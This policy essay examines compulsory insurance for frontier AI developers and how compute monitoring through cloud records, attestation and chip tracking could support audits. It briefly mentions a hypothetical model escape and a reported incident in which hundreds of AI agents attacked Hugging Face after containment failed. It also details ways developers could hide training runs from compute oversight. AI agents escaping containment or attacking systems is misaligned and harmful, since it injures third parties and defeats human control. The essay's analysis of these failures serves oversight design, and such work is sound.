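The government would set the minimum cover for different circumstances and check that insurers could pay claims. Weil argues that officials could do this without judging which models are safe. That seems too optimistic, because they would still have to decide how much cover a developer needs, which depends on how much harm its models could do.

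Policies would run for a year and cover the whole company. A new frontier training run, a decision to publish a model's weights or an unexpected capability would prompt the insurer to reassess the developer, but routine updates would not. The insurer would set its price from training compute, test results and how the developer releases its models, and would charge more where there was little evidence. A developer could therefore lower its premium by giving evaluators more access. Unlike a safe harbour, the policy would not give the developer immunity from lawsuits.

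### What the premium leaves out

Weil concedes that premiums would barely reflect the most extreme risks. Suppose that a developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $100 million loss and a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a $1 billion loss, and that its policy pays at most $50 million.

| Loss | Yearly chance | Expected harm | Expected insured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1% | $1 million | $0.5 million |
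| $1 billion | 0.1% | $1 million | $0.05 million |
| Total | | $2 million | $0.55 million |

The larger loss makes up half of the expected harm but only one-eleventh of what the insurer expects to pay. A safeguard that halved the chance of either loss would prevent $500,000 of expected harm a year, but it would save the insurer $25,000 if it addressed the larger loss and $250,000 if it addressed the smaller one. The insurer would therefore push much harder for safeguards against the smaller loss.

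A higher limit would reduce this distortion. With a $500 million limit, the larger loss would make up a third of the insurer's expected payments, and with a $1 billion limit it would make up half. But some catastrophes would cause losses above any limit, and an insurer that would go bankrupt in one has no more at stake than a paid auditor. Weil notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion and accepts that no private pool of capital could cover an AI catastrophe on that scale.

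Weil would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of risks that premiums do not reflect. Disclosure matters because an insurer may discover dangers it will never have to pay for. If its engineers found that a model could help someone shut down a power grid, officials would need to know, even if the damage would far exceed the policy limit. Liability for false assessments would work only if someone exposed them before a catastrophe, because an insurer bankrupted by the catastrophe could not pay.

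Weil also wants courts to respond to near misses with punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim. Suppose a model escapes and does $2 million of damage, and a court finds that the same carelessness had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in harm. The court could add $100 million to the $2 million, so that the developer paid for the risk while it still had the money. But a court that put the chance at 1 in 100 would add $1 billion instead, and experts could easily disagree by that much.

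Weil argues that insurers would reduce extreme risks even without these remedies, because many precautions prevent both small and large losses. The Hugging Face breach involved weakened safeguards and failed containment, which could also lead to much worse accidents. The argument is convincing for containment and security but less so for biological weapons, where a model might contribute to a huge loss without ever having caused a small one. An insurer with a low coverage limit would have little reason to pay for tests of that danger.

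### Nuclear power: every operator pays

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is the most common model for covering losses above an ordinary policy's limit. According to CSIS, Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for work on deep learning, has called for compulsory AI insurance based on it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the Act's current figures.

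Each nuclear site must carry $500 million of private insurance against harm to the public. The average premium per site was about $1.5 million in 2025, or 0.3 per cent of the limit. (The insurers who spoke to Trout suggested 6 to 10 per cent for catastrophic AI risks.) If an accident causes more than $500 million in damage, all the operators share the excess, wherever the accident happened. They pay up to about $158 million for each of the 95 reactors in the scheme, or about $15 billion. A surcharge of up to 5 per cent brings the total to just over $16 billion.

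The operators owe nothing beyond that. For any further damage, the NRC promises only that Congress will "determine whether additional disaster relief is required", though supporters of an AI version of this scheme often describe the government as the third layer. After an accident that caused $50 billion in damage, victims could therefore count on compensation for about a third of their losses.

Insurers have a reason to inspect plants under the private layer. The shared layer gives each operator a reason to care how its rivals behave, but does less to make that operator careful. The Congressional Research Service (2025) explains that the scheme assesses all large reactors equally, so the company that caused the accident pays no more per reactor than the others. An operator with one reactor would pay about 1 per cent of the shared bill for its own accident, though it would also lose its plant.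 Because liability stops at about $16 billion, the scheme gives operators no reason to prevent damage above that amount.

Federal rules in the eCFR require reactor operators to show every year that they could pay their share, and allow the regulator to suspend or revoke the licence of any operator without enough cover. The rules also limit each reactor's payments to about $24.7 million per accident in any one year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

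The shared layer would be hard to copy for AI. If six developers had to raise $15 billion equally, each would owe $2.5 billion. That would give them a strong reason to watch one another, but they are competitors with valuable secrets and might not let a rival's engineers inspect their laboratories. A frontier developer also has no operating licence for a regulator to suspend, so the law would need another penalty for failing to insure.

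### Terrorism: the government shares the bill

Terrorism insurance became a public programme after the private market failed. Insurers lost $32.5 billion in the attacks of 11 September 2001, and many then restricted terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Trout writes that major construction projects and commercial aviation stopped because bank loans often required such cover.

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses, but businesses do not have to buy it (InsureReinsure, *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034*, 2026). In return, the US Treasury pays part of the losses from a certified attack. Once total losses pass $200 million, each insurer pays a deductible of 20 per cent of its previous year's premiums in the covered lines of business, and the Treasury pays 80 per cent of its losses above that. An insurer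 with $1 billion in such premiums and $700 million in losses would pay $300 million, and the Treasury $400 million. The programme covers at most $100 billion of losses a year.

The Treasury charges insurers nothing in advance for this promise, so the federal share gives nobody a reason to reduce the risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) calls the programme a "straight subsidy" and cites evidence that it has created moral hazard. AIUC, which sells AI insurance, led the report, and its co-authors include staff of insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI. Free cover would probably do more harm in AI, because a developer decides how carefully to contain its own models, while the owner of an office tower has little control over whether terrorists attack it.

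The federal terrorism insurance programme has never had to pay a claim, according to Congressman Mike Flood's office in *House Passes Congressman Flood's Terrorism Risk Insurance Reauthorization Bill* (2026). Even so, it has become hard to do without. When it briefly lapsed at the end of 2014, exclusions that insurers had filed in advance took effect automatically, and businesses lost their terrorism cover without notice, according to Senator Crapo's office in *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*. In December 2026 Congress sent the president a bill to extend the programme, which would otherwise expire at the end of 2027 (Hemenway, 2026, *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk*).

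### A staged backstop for AI

In a paper funded by Fathom, which promotes licensed verifiers, CSIS calls on Congress to prepare a federal backstop for AI with layers like those of the Price-Anderson Act. Its main concern is that losses from one faulty model could accumulate. Private insurance would cover roughly the first $500 million. The industry would then fund a pool in the low tens of billions of dollars, and the government would pay only for losses above that. CSIS says the order of payment matters more than the exact amounts, because companies and insurers that pay first still have a reason to prevent losses.

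Congress would design the backstop now but wait for better data on AI incidents before setting the amounts. CSIS wants the law to define in advance which model failures qualify, how large the total loss must be and who certifies the event. Clear definitions could prevent disputes like the one between the drug company Merck and its insurers over about $1.4 billion in losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. The insurers said an exclusion for acts of war applied, and the two sides did not settle until January 2024.

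CSIS admits that the nuclear model fits AI imperfectly. About a hundred reactors stand at known sites under one regulator, and an accident is easy to identify. A faulty AI model could harm thousands of companies in different industries. Congress would also have to decide how to divide the pool's funding between developers and the businesses that use their models, which CSIS leaves open.

CSIS argues that the backstop would cost nothing if private insurers could cover the losses. That is true of claims, but a developer that expected public money after a disaster might take less care beforehand. Trout and colleagues reply that this danger already exists, because voters would expect the government to help after a catastrophe whatever the law said. If the government promises this help in advance, it can demand premiums and security measures in return. They note that Price-Anderson has earned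 the government modest net revenue. The government could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of, for example, whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

Leung and colleagues think a government backstop could cover larger losses than any other arrangement they consider. They also think it is the least likely to win political support in the near term, because no AI disaster has yet forced governments to act. Congress created the terrorism insurance programme only after a disaster.

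### Insurance among the developers themselves

Trout would start with a voluntary, non-profit mutual insurer owned by the developers. Each developer would pay according to its risk and the scale of its operations. The government would only have to signal that it did not object. Federal law already exempts insurers from much of antitrust law, though the mutual could not arbitrarily shut out a rival. If the developers failed to form a mutual, the government could require catastrophe cover and make insurers provide it jointly.

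A mutual could borrow engineers from its members and pay for safety research that no single developer would fund. Trout and colleagues cite Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by nuclear operators, as a precedent. But according to the NRC, this mutual covers the cost of stabilising and cleaning up the operators' own sites. The private cover for harm to the public comes from American Nuclear Insurers, which is not a mutual. Operators have an interest in protecting their own plants, so the mutual's success is weaker evidence that AI developers would police one another to protect outsiders.

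Trout rightly argues that the mutual would be a more independent check than a captive because no single member would control its board. But the members might all want low premiums and fast releases. Outside directors and a duty to share inspection reports with a regulator would reduce this problem.

Others expect the market to develop without a mandate. According to CSIS, the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about the insurability of AI would prove "exaggerated or unwarranted". They note that existing policies pay some AI claims, and expect a dedicated market to develop as one did for cyber risk. This is plausible for businesses that use AI, but less so for catastrophes caused by developers, because a company has little financial reason to insure against damages it could never pay.

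### Can insurers price the risk, and will they sell?

Insurers have almost no record of serious losses caused by frontier models. Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches before they had any record of satellite losses, and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. An insurer needs only a price it is willing to offer, and it can set that price high when it is unsure. Trout finds that insurers have priced catastrophic risks fairly well when they knew they were covering them, but badly when they had not considered them, as with terrorism before 2001 and pandemics before 2020. This is a good reason to make insurers study AI disaster scenarios, but it does not show that they could tell a careful laboratory from a careless one, which Weil's proposal requires.

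Insurers may also refuse to sell. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few would offer a developer several hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, but that the market would probably fail if the law required much more than $500 million. Weil says the system is working if a developer cannot afford its premium and has to slow down. That is reasonable when the premium reflects the danger, but if every insurer refuses because none understands the technology, careful developers have to stop along with careless ones.

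Investors could supply some of the missing money through catastrophe bonds. They put money into a trust and earn a high return, but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Trout and colleagues note that such bonds provide only about 0.5 per cent of cyber cover, partly because the trust has to hold enough money for the largest possible payout. Investors also won't buy the bonds until someone has estimated the risk, so the bonds do not remove the need for auditors.

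### Who would have to buy it?

A badly designed requirement could shut out new companies. Suppose the law required $2 billion of cover and insurers charged an annual premium of 8 per cent of that limit, or $160 million. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could pay the premium with less than 1 per cent of it, but a start-up with revenue of $60 million could not pay it.

Trout compares two designs. In the worse one, many developers and users of AI must buy about $100 million of cover for a wide range of harms. Insurers compete for the business, exclude catastrophes where they can and put little effort into inspection, while the largest companies insure themselves through captives, which are insurers they own. In the better one, only the few leading developers must insure, which would spare most start-ups. Each must buy at least $2 billion of cover against named catastrophes from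 a financially strong insurer, which could be a mutual but not a captive. The ban on captives also matters for competition, because if the largest companies insured themselves, their smaller rivals would have to pay whatever the remaining insurers charged.

Moral hazard, the risk that insured developers will take less care, is easier to handle. Weil would make developers bear part of each loss. Insurance is also unlikely to make developers much less careful about the largest losses, because a developer that couldn't pay the damages already has little financial reason to prevent them.

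### What if nobody knows who is liable?

Liability insurance pays only when the customer is legally liable, and it is unclear when a developer is liable for what others do with its model. The European Union proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Suppose a criminal uses a model to cause $100 million of damage, and the insurer sees a 20 per cent chance that a court would hold the developer liable. The insurer's expected cost is then $20 million. A safeguard that prevented the crime would save the public $100 million but save the insurer only $20 million. Lawyers who halved the chance of losing in court would save the insurer $10 million without preventing any harm.

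Liability without proof of fault, which Trout favours and nuclear operators already face, would remove much of this uncertainty. Trout and colleagues add that the law could make one company answerable to victims and let it recover money from others afterwards, so that insurers would know whose policy had to pay. They also report a disagreement about punitive damages. Limiting these damages would make the risk easier to insure, but Weil wants more of them after near misses. The cost would be very hard for insurers to predict if they had to cover the awards, but the threat would still make developers more careful if they had to pay the awards themselves.

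### A verifier, an insurer or both

CSIS defends licensed verifiers against Weil's criticism. It points out that verifiers would answer to a public authority, unlike rating agencies before 2008, and that bills in Ohio and Connecticut would bar verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. It also argues that verifiers need not replace insurers, because an insurer that relies on a verifier's report still has its own money at risk.

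| | Licensed verifier | Insurer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of error | Loss of reputation, clients or licence | Claims, up to the policy limit | Insurer pays claims; verifier can lose its licence |
| Expertise | Specialists in AI evaluation | Skilled at pricing, but must hire or buy AI expertise | Insurer can use the verifier's tests |
| Extreme risks | Can assess them if the law requires it | Little reason to assess losses far above the limit | Verifier assesses what the insurer will not pay for |
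| Public accountability | Licence conditions and reports to officials | Mainly rules on solvency and conduct, unless the law adds disclosure | Officials can compare two assessments |

Insurers and verifiers are best suited to different sizes of loss. The verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would assess catastrophic risk, while insurance cover may run out at losses well below the $1 billion in damage that state laws set as the threshold for a catastrophic incident. Weil suggests amending the Act to tie verification to insurance, but if insurers replaced the verifiers entirely, they would take over the assessment of catastrophic risk, which is the work they have the least incentive to do.

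A better amendment would keep the verifiers for catastrophic risk, have a public body choose them, and require the leading developers to insure against smaller losses. The insurer would choose and pay its own evaluators, and the law would require it to report any sign of a larger danger to the verifier and the government. Congress could start with a coverage limit that insurers are willing to sell, perhaps $300 million, and raise it as insurers learned to price the risk.

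## What can compute monitoring show, and who should do it?

An auditor needs to know when a developer has done a big training run, and so does an insurer that wants to reprice the developer's policy afterwards. They could ask the developer, but chip makers, power companies and data-centre operators also have some record of the run, because training a frontier model takes so much computing power, or compute. Compute monitoring means collecting those records and comparing them with what the developer says.

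### Why a large training run leaves records

A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token. Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. For each token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the estimate.

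A model with 10^12 active parameters that trains on 2 × 10^13 tokens therefore needs:

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

Nvidia's H100, a widely used training chip, has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. In practice it might reach 4 × 10^14, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At that speed, the run would take about 3.5 million chip-days, or 35,000 chips for 100 days. Newer chips are faster, so a developer would need fewer of them.

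Estimates like this are sensitive to small errors. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) calculates that 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34 per cent of their peak performance. Those assumptions give about 38,000 chips, though a data-centre operator would notice a job of either size.

If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, 35,000 chips need 49 megawatts, about as much as 40,000 American homes. Renting them for about 100 days at $2 per chip per hour costs almost $170 million.

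Physical traces like these are the main reason researchers became interested in overseeing AI through compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. Outsiders can detect a large cluster of chips and measure its capacity, and a supplier can refuse to sell or rent chips to a particular customer. A few companies also dominate the design and manufacture of advanced chips, so a government has few to deal with.

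### What each kind of record can establish

The cheapest method is to make developers report their own training runs. President Biden's 2023 executive order required this for runs above 10^26 operations, until the Trump administration rescinded it. The order also required owners to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations a second. The 35,000 chips in the example would have reached about a third of that speed, so a developer that concealed the run could have used a cluster that nobody had to report.

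A cloud provider, which rents out chips in its data centres, can check the developer's account. Heim and colleagues compare the provider to a bank, which has to know who its customers are and investigate suspicious transactions. Providers already collect customers' names, payment details and IP addresses. A determined customer can fake much of this, so Heim and colleagues suggest adopting the stricter checks that banks use for risky clients, such as finding out who ultimately owns the company. Few customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model, so a provider could investigate each one.

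Billing records are much harder to fake, because the provider creates them. They are most useful for ruling out large training runs. A customer that rented 5,000 H100s for 100 days could have performed at most 4.3 × 10^25 operations, even with every chip constantly at peak speed, so it cannot have trained a model above 10^26 operations on those chips alone. A customer that rented 35,000 chips for the same period could have trained such a model, but it could also have trained ten smaller ones or run a chatbot.

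A provider can look at signals from outside the workload to tell these apart without reading the customer's code. In a large training run, tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate, exchange data in regular patterns and send little to the internet. Providers told Heim and colleagues that they often already collect such signals to improve their services. In one experiment, a classifier trained on signals like these reached 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of AI model.

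A 5 per cent error rate may be too high. A provider with 2,000 large workloads a year that were not frontier training could get 100 false alarms. The researchers also ran most of the workloads themselves, with nobody trying to hide anything. A developer could disguise a training run by varying its pace or adding irrelevant traffic, though this would probably slow the run and raise its cost.

Hardware attestation could reveal more. Some chips contain a protected area that can sign a statement about the chip's work without exposing the code or data. In principle, a developer could use this to prove that it ran a particular safety test or left a particular dataset out of training. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use, and the trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute has so far worked only on small models. Each chip can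 attest only to its own work. A developer could hand over perfect records from 30,000 chips while training a secret model on another 35,000, so an auditor first needs to know how many chips the developer has.

### Chip tracking in Congress

The US government cannot yet reliably count AI chips, even those whose export it controls. A researcher at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers for *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control agency, has no reliable way to know where chips go after the first export.

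One proposal is to check a chip's location with a "ping". A server at a known location sends the chip a signal, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply within 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. A reply from a chip smuggled to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds, and the smugglers could not speed it up. A slow reply does not prove that a chip has been moved, however, because an honest owner may have a bad connection. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that GPS would not work as well, because its signals do not get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake.

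Estimates of the cost and value of these checks differ. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the policy institute IAPS, estimates that a software-based system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, and would work better alongside a central register of chips. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". It favours pings backed by physical inspections, which would give officials leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that the method has significant shortcomings. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published in Tech Policy Press, argues that tracking does not suit the way companies build, deploy and move chips.

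The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

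The Chip Security Act has become more flexible as it has moved through Congress. A text submitted to the US House of Representatives (2025) would have required every covered chip to have a way of verifying its location before export. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), the version that a House committee approved in March 2026 lets the Commerce Department choose the method. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that one option is a "periodic" inspection. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips before they arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the PIP breast-implant fraud showed the same weakness in European product checks.

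Some opponents fear that tracking would let the government switch chips off remotely. *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page supporting the bill of that name, replies that the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes says only that the Act does not require them.

Chip tracking now has a good chance of becoming law. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed a group of chip bills on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Five days later, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The bill would also make the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access to AI chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). The House had not yet voted on the bill when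 the text came out.

These measures aim to keep chips from China and would do little to help monitor American developers. The March version of the Chip Security Act covers chips that companies export or transfer abroad, so a developer training a model in Texas would not have to prove where its chips are. The remote-access licence could matter more, because a cloud provider would have to find out who its users are to tell whether they need a licence.

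### Four ways to stay below the count

A developer can also train a large model without any single record showing it, for example by splitting the run among providers. If four providers each performed a quarter of the example run, each would record 3 × 10^25 operations, well below the threshold in American law. The developer could use all 35,000 chips at one provider for 25 days, then copy the model to the next. A copy of a trillion-parameter model is only about two terabytes, which would not stand out in a cloud provider's traffic. Heim and colleagues want providers to record how fast a customer is computing as well as the total, because 35,000 connected chips are suspicious even on the first day. That would not catch a developer that used a smaller cluster at each of four providers at once, unless somebody added up all four providers' records.

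Reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many practice answers and learns from the good ones, makes the total harder to calculate. Writing each token takes about two operations per active parameter, and learning from it takes about six more. If the example model wrote and learned from 5 × 10^12 tokens, this would add 4 × 10^25 operations, a third as many as the original run used. Much of this work would look to a provider like a model answering customers. The developer could also spread the writing across distant data centres, since the copies of the model need to exchange much less data than in ordinary training.

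Some developers own their data centres, and Google also designs its own AI chips, so no cloud provider bills it for computing and no chip company has a full record of its purchases. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to a company's internal computing, but the company would be keeping records on itself. An outsider could compare those records with electricity bills, construction permits and orders to chip factories. Those documents would show how much computing the company could do, but little about what it did with that capacity.

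As training methods improve, a developer could openly train a model as dangerous as today's without reaching the threshold. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations in 2026 would take 4 × 10^25 in 2027 and 1.3 × 10^25 in 2028.

### What the number of operations leaves out

Even a complete record of operations cannot show whether a model is safe. Two developers could use the same chips for the same 100 days and get identical bills, even if one included detailed virology data that the other had removed. Compute is a reasonable guide to general ability among models trained at about the same time with similar methods, but it does not show which skills a model has. Sastry and colleagues warn that specialised models can be dangerous with relatively little compute. Biden's order dealt with one such case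 by setting a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than its general threshold.

Compute records also reveal little about how a company uses a model internally. A provider might see that 20,000 chips were running a finished model, but not whether the model was answering customers, writing the company's code or taking a hacking test. When about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, their chip use probably looked much like that of agents doing ordinary work.

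### Is 10^26 operations a good trigger?

A compute threshold has a big advantage over a capability test because a developer knows before training starts whether the model will cross it, while capabilities cannot be tested until the model exists. A compute provider can also use its billing records to check whether a customer crossed the threshold, and the threshold exempts nearly every company that uses AI.

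Whether a developer has crossed a compute threshold depends on which operations count toward it. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modifications in the total. If a developer used 8 × 10^25 operations for the original training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and the model would cross the threshold. The definition does not mention failed experiments, or the compute that another model used to write training data. A developer could leave both out and argue that it had counted correctly.

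A threshold based on compute alone would also eventually cover organizations that the law has little reason to audit. At $2 per chip-hour, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million. If the price halved every two years, the same run would cost about $17 million after six years, and some universities might be able to afford it. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by adding revenue and spending tests. Any company that trained a model above the threshold would have to publish a report with each release and report serious incidents, but only those with enough revenue and AI spending would need an audit or a licensed verifier. Spending is a useful test because it includes the cost of experiments, security and evaluation as well as the final run, and financial auditors already know how to check it.

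However, a company has to pass all of these tests before it needs an audit, so the money tests can only make the group smaller. A developer that spent $5 billion and built a very capable model with 9 × 10^25 operations would not count as a frontier developer. A laboratory that spent $5 billion on much larger models but had no revenue would not need an audit. The bill requires officials to review the thresholds at least every two years and to consider gains in efficiency, but it only lets them raise the thresholds. They could therefore exempt small developers as training became cheaper, but could not bring back dangerous models that had fallen below the thresholds.

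It would be better if officials could also lower the compute threshold, and if very high AI spending alone required an audit. Crossing 10^26 operations is a good reason to examine a model, but models below that threshold can still warrant scrutiny.

### What auditors and insurers could do with the records

An auditor could use compute records to look for training runs that a developer had left out of its account. Take a developer that controls 100,000 H100s for 90 days, or 9 million chip-days, and gives the auditor this account of them:

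| Declared use | Million chip-days |
|---|---|
| One large training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations | 3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.0 |
| Serving customers | 3.2 |
| Experiments | 0.8 |
| Unexplained | 0.5 |

The unexplained half a million chip-days could be repairs and idle time, or a secret training run of about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, which would exceed the European Union's threshold but not the American one. A run of 10^26 operations would take 2.9 million chip-days, so it could not fit in the gap. The developer could still hide one by overstating the chip-days it used for something else. If it claimed to have used 3.2 million chip-days to serve customers, the auditor could compare that figure with the number of tokens the developer billed them for. Such checks would let an auditor at Brundage and colleagues' third assurance level conclude that no large run was missing.

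Auditors could also use compute records to time their visits. A yearly audit might take place months after a major training run, but if the cloud provider notified the auditor in the run's first week, the auditor could examine the safety tests as staff carried them out.

Weil compares AI insurance with workers' compensation, where the insurer bases the premium on the employer's estimated payroll and adjusts it at the end of the year to match the actual payroll. An AI insurer could do the same with compute. If it charged $1 million for each 10^25 operations of training, a developer that expected to use 10^26 would pay $10 million in advance. If the compute provider's bills later showed 2.2 × 10^26, the developer would owe another $12 million. This method is crude because it would charge a careful developer as much as a careless one, but the insurer could apply it without understanding the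 model. The adjustment would come too late to affect a run in progress, so the policy should require the developer to give notice before any large run.

### One undeclared training run

Suppose an American developer with $700 million in yearly revenue trains the example model without telling anyone outside the company. It rents 35,000 chips from an American cloud provider. At 1.2 × 10^24 operations a day, the training run passes the EU's threshold on day 9 and the American one on day 84.

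The provider knows from the contract that the customer could be training a frontier model. Within a week or two, it can see from the steady use of the chips that this is likely. The provider might ask the customer about the run, but it doesn't want to lose a $170 million customer and has no particular reason to contact the authorities.

State regulators therefore hear nothing while training continues. If staff use the new model for six months before release, California might first learn of it from one of the developer's regular risk summaries, and only if the company has assessed the risk.

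An auditor arrives the following year and asks for a list of major training runs, but the new model is missing from it. The auditor may never find out if it relies on interviews and the files it receives. If it asks for all the company's cloud bills, it finds $170 million in charges that the listed runs don't account for. It would have to know which providers to ask about, though, since a developer that hid the run could also leave out the provider.

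The insurer priced its policy on last year's smaller models, and it learns of the run only if the developer or the auditor tells it. If the policy required notice of large runs, the insurer could raise the price or refuse a later claim. Without that requirement, it covers a much larger risk than it charged for.

| Step | Legal duty in December 2026 | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider tells a regulator | No general US duty to report an American customer's run | The remote-access licence in the defence bill, though probably only for some foreign users |
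| Developer tells a US regulator | No duty in California or Illinois to announce a run; California requires summaries of internal-use risk assessments | The FRONTIER Act would make large developers register, but not list their runs |
| Developer tells the European Commission | Yes, within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations, if it will offer the model in the EU | |
| Auditor checks the developer's account | None yet | The Illinois audit, from 2028; the FRONTIER Act |
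| Developer tells its insurer | None beyond the terms of the policy and the duty to answer the insurer's questions honestly | A compulsory insurance law |

The first of the missing duties would be the most useful, because the provider is the only outsider that knows about the run while it is happening. The FRONTIER Act's reporting duties apply to developers and the licensed verifiers they hire, so a provider could still choose not to report the run.

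### Who should hold the records?

| Holder | Conflict of interest | Customer privacy | Trade secrets | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Earns money from the developer, and may own shares in it or compete with it | Already has the data, but could start to look more closely | Could learn about a rival's plans | Already protects the data; each provider holds only part of it |
| Auditor | Depends on the developer if the developer chooses it | Sees only its own clients | Bound by contract, but staff may move to rivals | Often small, with less money for security |
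| Government agency | No fees at stake, but open to political pressure | Could use the data for surveillance | Risk of leaks or of favouring one company | A central target for spies |
| International body | Less dependent on any one company or country | Has to satisfy many different privacy laws | Countries may suspect one another of stealing secrets | The most attractive target of all |

Cloud providers are the obvious choice to monitor compute because they already have the records, but several have a stake in the results. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and rent computing power to it, and Google also competes with it. A provider that reported strictly on its customers might also lose them to one that did not. Requiring all providers to report by law would remove most of that disadvantage, and a standard format would make it possible to combine their reports.

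No single provider or auditor can do that addition, since each sees only part of the market. A government agency could, without seeing customers' code or data. A report could contain the customer's name, the number and type of chips, the dates and the estimated number of operations. Even this would be commercially sensitive, because a rival could use it to guess when the next model was coming. The reports should therefore cover only the largest customers, as Sastry and colleagues recommend for compute controls generally. The agency should need a court order or a specific suspicion to get anything more detailed.

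The agency could also hire a private body to run the system. CSET recommends this for chip tracking. A certified third party would operate the servers that ping the chips, so that neither chip makers nor their customers control the results. The same body could receive the providers' reports, as long as developers did not choose or pay it.

An international body could catch a developer that split its training between countries or moved it to one with weaker rules. Sastry and colleagues discuss a possible international register of AI chips. But the United States and China are unlikely to give outsiders a full list of their most advanced computing centres, because it could be used to pick targets in a war. Governments that trust each other could begin by exchanging compute totals for customers that appear in more than one country.

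For now, the most practical arrangement is for cloud providers to keep detailed records and send a national agency short reports on their largest customers. Developers with their own data centres should file the same reports, and their auditors should check those reports against chip purchases and power bills. If the agency's compute total for a developer does not match what the developer told its auditor, the agency should tell the auditor, who can then ask to see the logs.
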